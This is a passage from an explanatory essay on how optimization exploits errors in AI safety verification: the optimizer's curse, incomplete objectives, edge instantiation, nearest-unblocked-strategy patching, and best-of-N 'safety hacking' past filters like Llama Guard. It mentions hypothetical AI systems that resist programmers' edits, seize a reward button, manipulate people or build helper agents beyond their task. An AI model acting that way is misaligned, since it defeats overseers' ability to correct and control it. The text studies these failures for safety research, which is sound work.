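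Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result by comparing the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate is zero on average, because that option isn't picked using the estimates. The chosen option's average overestimate therefore can't be negative.

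The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, they originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation. The curse also weakens when the options share errors, and it disappears when all the options have exactly the same error, as in the reactor.

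Selecting options that appear to satisfy a constraint also introduces bias. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers choosing a strategy whose estimated cost must fit a budget. Even if every cost estimate is right on average, keeping only the strategies that appear affordable favours those whose cost is underestimated. One remedy is to hold back part of the budget in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. Marks (2013) describes a related effect called the satisficer's curse, in which a decision maker who accepts an option because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will tend to overvalue it, even without looking for the best one.

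The curse is much worse if the unsafe plans also perform better. Suppose a planner has 100 plans, 90 of them five degrees below the true limit and 10 of them five degrees above it. The verifier's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five degrees. Each safe plan has an 84 per cent chance of passing and each unsafe plan a 16 per cent chance, so the verifier accepts about 76 safe plans and 1.6 unsafe ones on average. A plan picked at random from these has only about a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe.

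If the ten unsafe plans have the ten highest yields, however, the planner will choose one of them whenever at least one passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If yield had nothing to do with safety, the probability of choosing an unsafe plan would stay near 2 per cent, and if the unsafe plans had the lowest yields, it would be practically zero. An auditor who checked a random sample of accepted plans would get the same reassuring result in all three cases.

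Using one model both to find a plan and to evaluate it adds to the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which every policy has a true benefit of zero, but the model used to select a policy still predicts a gain from it. A planner and verifier that share a world model also share its errors, so the verifier will not catch a plan that looks safe only because of one of those errors.

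Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation. This pulls surprisingly good estimates back towards typical values. In the example with 100 plans, an engineer who knew that the highest-yielding plans tend to run too hot could require more slack for those plans. Demski and Garrabrant accept the remedy in principle but point out that the calculation is often intractable and is trustworthy only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

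### Average error and uniform error

A bound on the error of every option protects an optimizer, while a low average error may not. Suppose a planner's estimate f̂ of the score differs from the true score f by at most ε for every feasible option. Let x̂ be the option with the highest estimate and x\* the option with the highest true score. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − ε ≥ f̂(x\*) − ε ≥ f(x\*) − 2ε.

If every yield estimate is within half a point of the true yield, the planner loses at most one point of yield by relying on the estimates, no matter how extensively it searches.

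This guarantee applies to the score, but safety depends on a threshold. Even if the model's runaway temperature is right to within half a degree, 150 °C may be unsafe, and an error that small could lead to an explosion. The engineers can use the same uniform bound to set a safety margin. If they keep the setting slightly more than half a degree below the model's runaway temperature, it is certain to be safe from runaway.

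An average error gives no such margin, yet developers usually measure a learned model's accuracy as an average over test data. A model of 10,000 plans can have an average error of 0.01 degrees while being exact for 9,999 plans and wrong by 100 degrees for the other. If that plan has the highest score, an exact maximizer will choose it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe how a low average error can give some protection. If the average error is at most c over a trusted distribution of options, and the planner picks at random from the best fraction q of that distribution, the expected overestimate is at most c/q. With c at 0.01 degrees and q at 1 per cent, the bound is one degree. With q at one in 10,000, it is 100 degrees, which is the whole error of the single bad plan. As the planner approaches exact maximization, q shrinks and the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

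### When the edge is safe

One reply is that the edge is safe if the world model is as cautious as Dalrymple and colleagues want, because V then contains no false acceptances. Lowering the reactor's limit to 135 °C, three standard deviations below the engineers' best estimate, reduces the risk from 50 to 0.13 per cent but lowers the yield by 5.6 points. It also raises the multiplier from 0.3 to 0.45 points per degree, so the operator has more to gain from getting the limit relaxed.

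The reply depends on the model being cautious about every plan the optimizer can reach and every relevant hazard. A low estimate of the runaway temperature does not protect against a corroded valve. It may also be hard to know how much caution is enough, since the three standard deviations in this example are only as reliable as the engineers' estimate of their own error.

Another reply is that the proof can account for the uncertainty. The verifier can check a plan against a probability distribution over world models or a set of them (an uncertainty set). For example, the specification could require a runaway risk of at most one in a thousand under the engineers' distribution. The planner would then choose about 134.5 °C.

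This works if the distribution is right, but the planner is now operating at a limit that depends on the distribution's tail. If the true standard deviation is 7 degrees instead of 5, the risk at 134.5 °C is about 1.4 per cent, fourteen times the permitted level. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learning methods give confident but wrong answers in new situations. In theory, Bayesian inference over possible world models solves this. The exact calculation is usually intractable, but they expect approximations to improve with more computing power. More computation can't help, though, if none of the candidate models is close to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that a prior can account in advance for the flaws in proposals that an optimizer has selected because they score well under that same prior.

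Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is a good answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. It is less convincing about side effects, because a system can predict that its plan will achieve its aim without predicting what else the plan will do.

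The remaining reply is that the verifier can use exact physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity don't matter for present AI systems. If the verifier uses those theories and the specification forbids the system to leave the domains where they hold, there should be no error for the optimizer to exploit. The limit of those domains becomes an explicit constraint. The optimizer may well push solutions up to that limit, which is harmless as long as the theories are accurate all the way there.

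Even with exact laws, the verifier needs an accurate description of the particular reactor, including its impurities and worn parts. Physics also can't correct a faulty specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immensely complex and suggest building up approximate models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as a continuous substance instead of tracking its molecules. If each layer comes with a proven bound on its error, the verifier can add these bounds to the required margin. But if a layer has only done well in tests, its error at the plan the optimizer chooses is unknown.

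## Unmentioned variables and the nearest unblocked strategy

Even an exact world model doesn't protect against a harm that the specification omits. Suppose the reactor has 100 kilowatts of electricity to divide between a stirrer, which raises the yield, and a scrubber, which removes toxic fumes from the exhaust. The world model describes both machines correctly, but the specification limits only the temperature. The planner gives all 100 kilowatts to the stirrer, because running the scrubber would lower the yield and no constraint requires it.

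The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. He writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compares this to King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

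An optimizer often pushes a free variable to an extreme, but not always. It does so when the move frees a resource that can improve the objective, such as power, time, money or space. If the plant also has a dimmer switch for office lights on a separate supply, every setting of the switch gives the same yield, and the planner may leave it alone.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system has perfect information about its environment, which no real system has. The objection is fair for outcomes that affect the system's score, but uncertainty about anything else gives the system no reason for caution. If it lacks information about how toxic the fumes are, it will still switch off the scrubber, because their toxicity doesn't affect the yield.

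### Edge instantiation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for what happens when the highest-scoring solution is a strange extreme that technically fits the goal. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system that has to make people smile. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The goal depends on the number of smiles but not their size, and smaller smiles leave room for more.

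Another example is an AI agent that has to fill a cauldron. Its designers expect it to add four buckets of water and stop, but if its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. The designers could forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but it could stay within that limit while building other agents that flood the workplace.

The designers could also change the objective, so that the agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. More water then adds nothing to the score. But the agent can't be certain of success, and it may be able to raise the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He accepts that a factory told to make 15 widgets has less reason to do anything drastic than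 one told to make as many as possible. But if v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

Once average production is 15, the system can still gain by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The system then pushes variance to an extreme.

A designer could instead have the system accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. A plan that causes a flood would still qualify, so the outcome depends on how the system picks among acceptable plans. According to Arbital, a single maximizing step anywhere in the process could lead the system to choose the flood, even if that step maximizes something trivial, such as free disk space.

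### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn Russell's observation into a theorem. They describe a state of the world by L attributes that people care about, such as the quality and diversity of the posts on a website. People's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Attribute i can't fall below a minimum bᵢ. A robot maximizes a proxy objective that rises with each of J < L attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

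If the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

This may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimization makes people arbitrarily badly off. Optimizing any incomplete proxy does so if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or below that level. (Formally, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set for every u.) Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds, because each further gain in one attribute adds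 less utility while still taking resources from the others.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the robot shifts resources towards these two, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are both at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

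An attribute that the objective ignores falls to the limit that the safety specification sets, or as far as physics allows if the specification sets no limit. For example, if a rule requires diversity and well-being to be at least 3, the robot will set both to exactly 3, and utility will end at about 18.8.

The easiest assumption to deny is that C rises with every attribute. That assumption rules out cases where improving one thing people value makes another easier to achieve. A well-maintained reactor may both leak less and produce more. Suppose fumes foul the stirrer, so the planner's score is p + 8√q, where p and q are the kilowatts given to the stirrer and the scrubber, and p + q = 100. The planner then gives the scrubber 16 kilowatts even though no rule requires it to.

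Such links are common, so the theorem doesn't show that every unmentioned variable will go to its worst value. But the planner protects the air only to the extent that doing so raises the yield, and running the scrubber at 16 kilowatts is not enough if the neighbours need 40. The link may also disappear if the planner finds a new option, such as a stirrer that fumes don't foul. This would be an extremal Goodhart effect, since clean air would raise the yield only under the old conditions.

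Another assumption is that the robot eventually gets as high a proxy score as possible. In the website example, a weaker optimizer that stopped when all four attributes were at 5 would have done exactly what people wanted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold every ignored attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility. They admit that this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody can list them. The second is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the safest choice in that case is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can keep improving their situation by choosing the attributes that currently give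 them the most utility per unit of resource, until too many attributes matter equally.

This second remedy requires people to rethink the objective each time. When operators see a bad plan, they may just forbid it, which is much simpler.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If designers forbid an optimizer's preferred plan, its next-best plan may be a very similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI system that has to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. Its programmers notice in time and add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine. They add penalties for all prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing a new drug. Later it considers building a machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and running an advertising campaign for it.

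Similarly, people who profit from a scheme often respond to a ban by switching to a variant that is barely legal. A comment on Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to stop one of its strategies, Eurisko found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

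Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem:

1. The system searches for options by their consequences, or by some other criterion that a similar option could also satisfy.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of a forbidden option.
3. The system has no complete and exact description of what people value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough to meet the precondition. A designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is strategically equivalent to it. Chess is much richer, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching how it evaluates positions. A bad chess program could still have the problem. If it keeps giving away its queen on the right edge of the board, forbidding that may only lead it to do the same on the left edge.

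The precondition about value is the most important one for safety specifications. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules that poison people has a complicated shape. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple because people already know what "bad" covers. One rule would be enough if the specification contained all of that knowledge, but without it, each patch covers only the part of "bad" that its writers thought of.

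### What a ban does to the best option

Suppose the objective is continuous and x\* is the best option in V. The operators ban an open region N around x\*, such as all options less than a certain distance away. The planner must now choose from V′, the part of V outside N. If V is closed and bounded, then V′ is too, and it has a best option x′ unless it is empty.

If there are banned options arbitrarily close to x′, then x′ lies on the edge of N, since x′ is not banned. Otherwise, some small ball around x′ contains no banned options, so V and V′ are identical inside it. Nothing in V′ scores higher than x′, so nothing in V inside the ball does either. x′ was therefore already a local peak of the objective over V before the ban.

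So the new best option is either on the edge of the ban or at a peak that was there all along. The reactor has only one peak between 100 and 150 °C, at 150 °C itself, so any ban around that setting sends the planner to the edge of the ban. (A ban on 150 °C alone strictly leaves no best setting, because the planner can always get a little closer to it.)

x′ is the best-scoring permitted option. The proof doesn't establish that it is also the closest one to x\*, as the name "nearest unblocked strategy" suggests, and it may be on the far side of a large banned region. If x′ is on a separate peak, the new plan may be quite unlike the old one, and could be perfectly safe or dangerous in some new way.

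### Two rounds of patching

Suppose the reactor's true runaway temperature is 147 °C. The planner chooses 150 °C, and there is an accident. The operators ban every setting less than two degrees from 150 °C, so the planner chooses 148 °C, and there is another accident. They ban the same range around 148 °C, and the planner chooses 146 °C, which is safe. The two bans have had the same effect as lowering the limit by four degrees.

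This worked because the plan had only one variable. Suppose the planner also chooses the dose of an additive, from 0 to 100 grams. Each gram adds 0.001 points to the yield and has no effect on runaway. The best permitted plan is 150 °C with 100 grams, for a yield of 87.6. After the accident, the operators ban temperatures above 146 °C at any dose within 10 grams of the dose used in the accident.

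The planner could now lower the temperature to 146 °C, which would reduce the yield by about 1.3 points, or stay at 150 °C and use 90 grams, which would reduce it by only 0.01 points. It stays at 150 °C, and there is a second accident. The operators extend the ban to doses within 10 grams of 90, and the planner moves to 80 grams at 150 °C. In each round it changes the dose slightly, which hardly affects the yield, and keeps the temperature that causes the accidents.

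The operators need eleven patches before the planner lowers the temperature. With three such additives they would need 11³ (1,331), and with six about 1.8 million. Each patch removes a region of the same width in every direction, so the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant variables.

After the first accident, any competent engineer would ban temperatures above 146 °C at every dose of the additive, because the engineer knows that the additive has nothing to do with runaway. A patch written without that knowledge will leave the cause in place if it describes the bad plan too closely.

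It also matters when people discover a bad plan. In the heroin story, the programmers catch the early plans before the system carries them out, so they lose only the time it takes to patch them. But the system later becomes able to stop them from editing it, and it then finds a new plan, which is to alter people's brains to produce large amounts of their own opiates. Arbital says the story might not end in disaster if the system kept submitting new kinds of plan for approval, never deceived its programmers and always let them edit it, but advises against relying on this.

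### When patching ends

If V is finite and each patch removes at least one unsafe option, patching must end. It must also end if V is continuous and bounded and each patch removes everything within some fixed distance of the bad option. Each later bad option is then at least that far from all earlier ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. But if the set is large, finishing could take too many patches to be practical. For example, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible plans with 1,000 steps and ten possible actions at each step.

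Operators may also have to start patching again after they seem to have finished. Suppose they have banned high temperatures at every dose from 0 to 100 grams, and then install a larger tank that allows 200. The planner goes back to 150 °C, now with 200 grams. Arbital predicts that this will happen whenever a system becomes more capable, because it can then consider options that didn't exist when people wrote the patches. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the patches are complete.

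A similar loop can end quickly in counterexample-guided synthesis, a standard way of writing programs automatically. A synthesizer proposes a program that passes all the test cases collected so far. A checker then either finds an input on which the program fails, which becomes a new test case, or proves that no such input exists.

Suppose the reactor's peak temperature is the heater setting plus the temperature of the incoming feed, which varies between 10 and 30 °C, and the specification limits the peak to 150 °C. The synthesizer starts with a feed of 10 °C as its only test case, so it proposes a setting of 140. The checker finds that a feed of 30 °C would give a peak of 170 °C. The synthesizer lowers the setting to 120, and the checker proves that no feed temperature in the range pushes the peak above the limit.

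The loop needed only one counterexample because "the feed may be at 30 °C" rules out every setting above 120 at once. A ban on settings close to 140 would have ruled out far fewer. If the checker had instead returned a feed of 11 °C, then 12, then 13, and so on up to 30, the loop would have needed twenty counterexamples. If the steps could be arbitrarily small, it might never have finished.

The loop's ending is trustworthy because the checker is complete, meaning that it finds a violation whenever there is one. But it looks only for violations of the specification within the world model. A false acceptance is by definition a plan that passes this check, so the loop can't find it however long it runs. Counterexample-guided synthesis can repair a plan that violates the specification, but repairing the specification itself requires counterexamples from another source, such as human reviewers,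 experiments or accidents.

### Learning a rule from the patches

An AI system might also work out the general rule behind a series of patches. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one. After they forbid several more colours, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hopes that a system could generalize much further, inferring from rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of patches would be rich enough for this, and whether the system would learn to manipulate people instead.

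One commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replies that the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they come from the button, and a system that learned this might try to control the button. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but didn't say which part he meant.

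After reactor accidents at doses of 100, 90 and 80 grams, a learner might conclude that temperatures above 146 °C are always dangerous, or that they are dangerous only with at least 80 grams of additive. Both rules fit the accidents, and the planner scores higher under the second. One accident at a dose of zero would have been more informative than all three, but the planner is unlikely to cause one early because it always tries the highest-yielding permitted plan. The learner therefore gets its examples from a narrow part of V.

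If the learned rule does generalize, it requires far fewer patches than the example with additives. But it is still only an estimate of where danger begins, with the same risk at its edge as any other limit.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments on Arbital's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of this reasoning but doubts that people will make the mistake it describes. He thinks a system that maximizes some quantity, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out a few bad solutions, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, and that sensible researchers will explore other designs. He suggests that AI researchers who dismiss the nearest unblocked strategy may mean only that advanced systems won't pursue explicitly defined goals.

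Yudkowsky replies that the disagreement may be about whether advanced AI systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", which he expects they will. He supposes Christiano would name approval-directed agents as an exception, since these choose actions that a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bets that such an agent would also maximize something once somebody worked out its design in detail. He offers to clarify in the article when the problem arises.

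This question is already answered for a planner that maximizes performance over a verified safe set, because the design includes a maximizer. Whether trained planners behave like maximizers is a separate question. Christiano's objection then concerns where the specification comes from. A temperature limit that engineers derive from an understanding of runaway isn't an ad hoc exclusion. But if they start with a weak specification and add a clause after every incident, they will have built the kind of system that he thinks nobody sensible would build. Commercial pressure makes this more likely than he allows, since a new clause is quicker to write than a new specification. Arbital raises the same worry about incentives to get the current system working now.

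### Permitting instead of forbidding

Arbital therefore suggests whitelisting, which means that an AI system should use only kinds of strategy that people have actively approved. The alternative, blacklisting, allows everything that nobody has forbidden, including any new option the system discovers.

The specification for a verified safe set can work like a blacklist, even though the verifier must approve every plan. If it only requires the reactor to stay at or below 150 °C, the verifier will approve any plan that does so, including one that switches off the scrubber. A whitelist would instead describe approved operating conditions, such as temperatures of 100 to 120 °C with the scrubber at 40 kilowatts or more.

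Whitelisting every plan individually would leave an optimizer with little to do, so the whitelist has to generalize from examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes learning a concept that is both simple and narrow. In its example, an AI system that has to make a safe burrito sees some burritos and some other things, and learns a concept that includes little beyond the burritos. According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a system that has seen twenty good burritos should then make a twenty-first that closely resembles them. Nobody would have to show it a poisoned burrito, because none of the twenty contained poison.

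It is hard to decide how narrow the concept should be and which similarities count. The same article gives the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a category. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" are both simple and fairly narrow, but only the first includes 9. Christiano (2016) also questions how such a system is supposed to generalize from its examples.

A comment on Arbital suggests that the system should make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given its uncertainty about what the word means. This would favour typical burritos over borderline ones, but only if the system has no other objective. If it also has to minimize cost, it will make the cheapest thing that still counts as a burrito.

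A whitelist therefore doesn't stop an optimizer from going to the boundary. With approved temperatures of 100 to 120 °C, the reactor planner will choose 120 °C. But a small error in the limit is likely to do less harm, because 121 °C is only outside the approved range, whereas 151 °C is above the predicted runaway temperature. The whitelist lowers yield by 13.5 points. Operators can recover some of this by widening the range a few degrees at a time and testing each step, though the tests must also cover everything else the planner can change.

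## How stronger search amplifies a small verification error

Widening or narrowing a limit changes which plans the verifier accepts. But even with a fixed verifier, the risk depends on how many plans the planner tries and how it chooses among those that pass.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

The simplest search proposes plans one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. Suppose 20 per cent of the proposals are safe and accepted, 1 per cent are false acceptances (unsafe plans that pass), and the verifier rejects the rest. Then 1 in 21 accepted plans (4.8 per cent) is unsafe. On a harder task, perhaps only 0.1 per cent of the proposals are safe and accepted. If false acceptances still make up 1 per cent of proposals, then 91 per cent of accepted plans are unsafe.

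Retrying doesn't change these shares, but it makes it more likely that the planner ends up with an accepted plan at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for correct answers that applies equally to safe plans. If a is the share of proposals that are safe and accepted, and s is the share that are accepted, the chance of getting a safe plan from N attempts is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

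The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one plan, which approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore never exceeds a/s. On the harder task, a planner that stopped early would be much less dangerous. A single attempt nearly always produces nothing, and produces an unsafe plan only 1 per cent of the time, whereas a hundred attempts produce an unsafe plan 61 per cent of the time and a safe one 6 per cent.

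When tasks vary in difficulty, the unsafe share of accepted plans also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose half of a planner's tasks are like the easier task above and half are like the harder one. After one attempt at each task, about 9 per cent of the accepted plans are unsafe. With unlimited retries, the share is 48 per cent, because the planner eventually gets an accepted plan for every hard task as well.

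Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. HumanEval's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined which programs were correct. More attempts solved more tasks, but a growing share of the accepted programs were wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even if computing was free. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. The harm from an explosion in a chemical plant is far more than four times the benefit of a good day's production, so this seriously limits retrying there.

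An error of 1 per cent is not large for tests of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding automatically generated tests to a sample of programming problems cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent. If 80 per cent of a planner's proposals were unsafe and 2.11 per cent of those passed, false acceptances would make up about 1.7 per cent of all proposals.

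This rate can also change when developers replace the planner. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, and Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' accepted programs are more often correct. But a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, so developers can't assume an error rate measured with an old planner applies to a new one.

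Checking each plan several times may not help, because a proof checker gives the same verdict every time and different verifiers can miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

### Choosing the best accepted plan

A planner that stops at the first accepted plan does not select for performance. An optimizer picks the accepted plan with the highest score, so its chance of picking an unsafe plan depends on how many of the top-scoring ones are unsafe.

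Suppose the reactor's true runaway temperature is 147 °C, and the planner draws N random temperatures between 100 and 150 °C. The verifier accepts the whole range, but the top 6 per cent of it is unsafe. If the planner used its first draw, it would have a 6 per cent chance of choosing an unsafe temperature. But it uses the draw with the highest yield, and yield rises all the way to 150 °C, so it chooses an unsafe temperature whenever it draws one. The probability of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.94ᴺ, which is 46 per cent for ten draws and 95 per cent for fifty.

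*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this kind of search for language models. The system writes N responses to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response that scores highest on a reward model, which is trained to rate quality. The paper calls it "safety hacking" when the returned response is a false acceptance.

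The failure can be divided into two stages. Contamination is the presence of unsafe responses among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the further increase in risk from choosing the highest-reward response. In the reactor, contamination is 6 per cent, and amplification raises the risk to 95 per cent over fifty draws.

To bound the total risk, pick any score t. Let A(t) be the probability that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response. If none of the N responses is a safe one above t but at least one is an unsafe one above t, the system must return an unsafe response. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

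(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ.

The upper bound uses the opposite case, in which at least one safe accepted response scores above t and no unsafe accepted response does. The system must then return a safe response, so the risk is at most one minus the probability of this case. Both bounds hold for every t, so each can use the t that makes it tightest.

The lower bound is simplest when some unsafe responses outscore every safe one. If t is the highest score a safe accepted response can reach, then A(t) is zero. If 1 per cent of all responses are unsafe, accepted by the filter and scored above t, the bound is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This is about 63 per cent at N = 100 and 99 per cent at N = 500.

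### The condition on high scores

Scores often have no such clear cut-off. Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk still approaches certainty if, as N grows, one can keep raising t so that two things happen:

1. The expected number of safe accepted responses above t, which is N × A(t), goes to zero.
2. The expected number of unsafe accepted responses above t, which is N × B(t), grows without limit.

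In other words, the unsafe responses must have the heavier upper tail, meaning that very high scores become relatively more common among them. Unsafe responses can still be rare overall and score lower on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier results of the same kind, in which Goodhart's law holds or fails depending on whether the goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail.

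Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39 per cent of candidates are safe and accepted, 1 per cent are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60 per cent. The true value of an accepted candidate is 0.8 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. The reward model adds random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

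With one candidate, the system returned an unsafe result in 2.3 per cent of the runs in which it returned anything. With 8,192 candidates, it did so in 99.96 per cent, and the average true value of its choice fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Out of 8,192 candidates, the verifier accepts about 82 unsafe ones and 3,200 safe ones. The best score is typically about 2.6 among the unsafe ones and 1.5 among the safe ones, because the unsafe candidates' larger errors outweigh their smaller number.

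When the errors had the same standard deviation for both groups, the risk instead fell as the search grew, reaching zero by N = 32, because the true difference in value decided the outcome. Choosing at random among accepted candidates kept the risk near its starting level regardless of how many there were.

A system can return an unsafe response even when its filter and reward model are very accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible responses, where the unsafe one passes the filter, has probability ε and gets a slightly higher reward than the safe one. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the filter and the reward model go to zero. But the system still returns the unsafe response if it appears at least once among the candidates, which is 95 per cent likely with about 3/ε candidates, or about three million if ε is one in a million. A tenfold improvement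 in the filter therefore offsets only a tenfold increase in search. In this case, developers have to judge an error rate against the number of candidates the system will consider.

### The language-model experiment

Wachi and colleagues also tested real language models on 714 prompts from three collections used to check whether models refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, filtered the responses, accepting those it gave a safety score of at least 0.95. Labels from a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the prompt collections, determined which accepted responses counted as unsafe.

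With a single response per prompt, 9.1 per cent of the accepted responses were unsafe. When the system instead chose the highest-scoring accepted response out of all 256, the unsafe share rose to 13.4 per cent with the Beaver reward model and fell to 6.8 per cent with the Skywork reward model.

The responses, filter decisions and safety labels were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the accepted responses. With 256 candidates, the filter accepted only unsafe responses in 1.6 per cent of cases, so any reward model would have selected an unsafe one. In another 11.7 per cent, Beaver rated an unsafe response above every safe one, while Skywork did so in only 5.3 per cent. Beaver's highest scores went relatively more often to unsafe responses, and Skywork's to safe ones. One possible reason is that the most helpful answer to a harmful request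 is often unsafe, so the result would depend on how heavily a reward model weights helpfulness alone.

Iyengar reports a similar reversal for correctness. On one set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest score from a combination of verifiers was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for methods based on language-model judges. On difficult science questions, the same method was right only about 43 per cent of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

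The increase from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent is far smaller than the increase in the simulation. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the Llama Guard filter with ShieldGemma, the increase was smaller still, from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent. The classifier that produced the labels also makes mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of objective can decide whether more search helps or harms, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Skywork's result also does not guarantee safety beyond 256 responses, since rarer responses with even higher scores might be unsafe.

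### From a learned filter to a formal verifier

Llama Guard is a neural network that estimates from the text whether a response is safe, without proving it. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish proof checkers from such imperfect verifiers because a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof. But an unsafe plan can have a correct proof if the world model or the specification is wrong.

The bounds therefore also apply to the verified safe set V. They require only that some accepted options are unsafe, that the planner draws its candidates independently, and that it picks the accepted candidate with the highest score. They hold whether a false acceptance comes from a neural network's error or from a wrong number in a world model. They also hold when the score is accurate. In the reactor, the planner measures the yield perfectly, and the unsafe settings score higher because they yield more.

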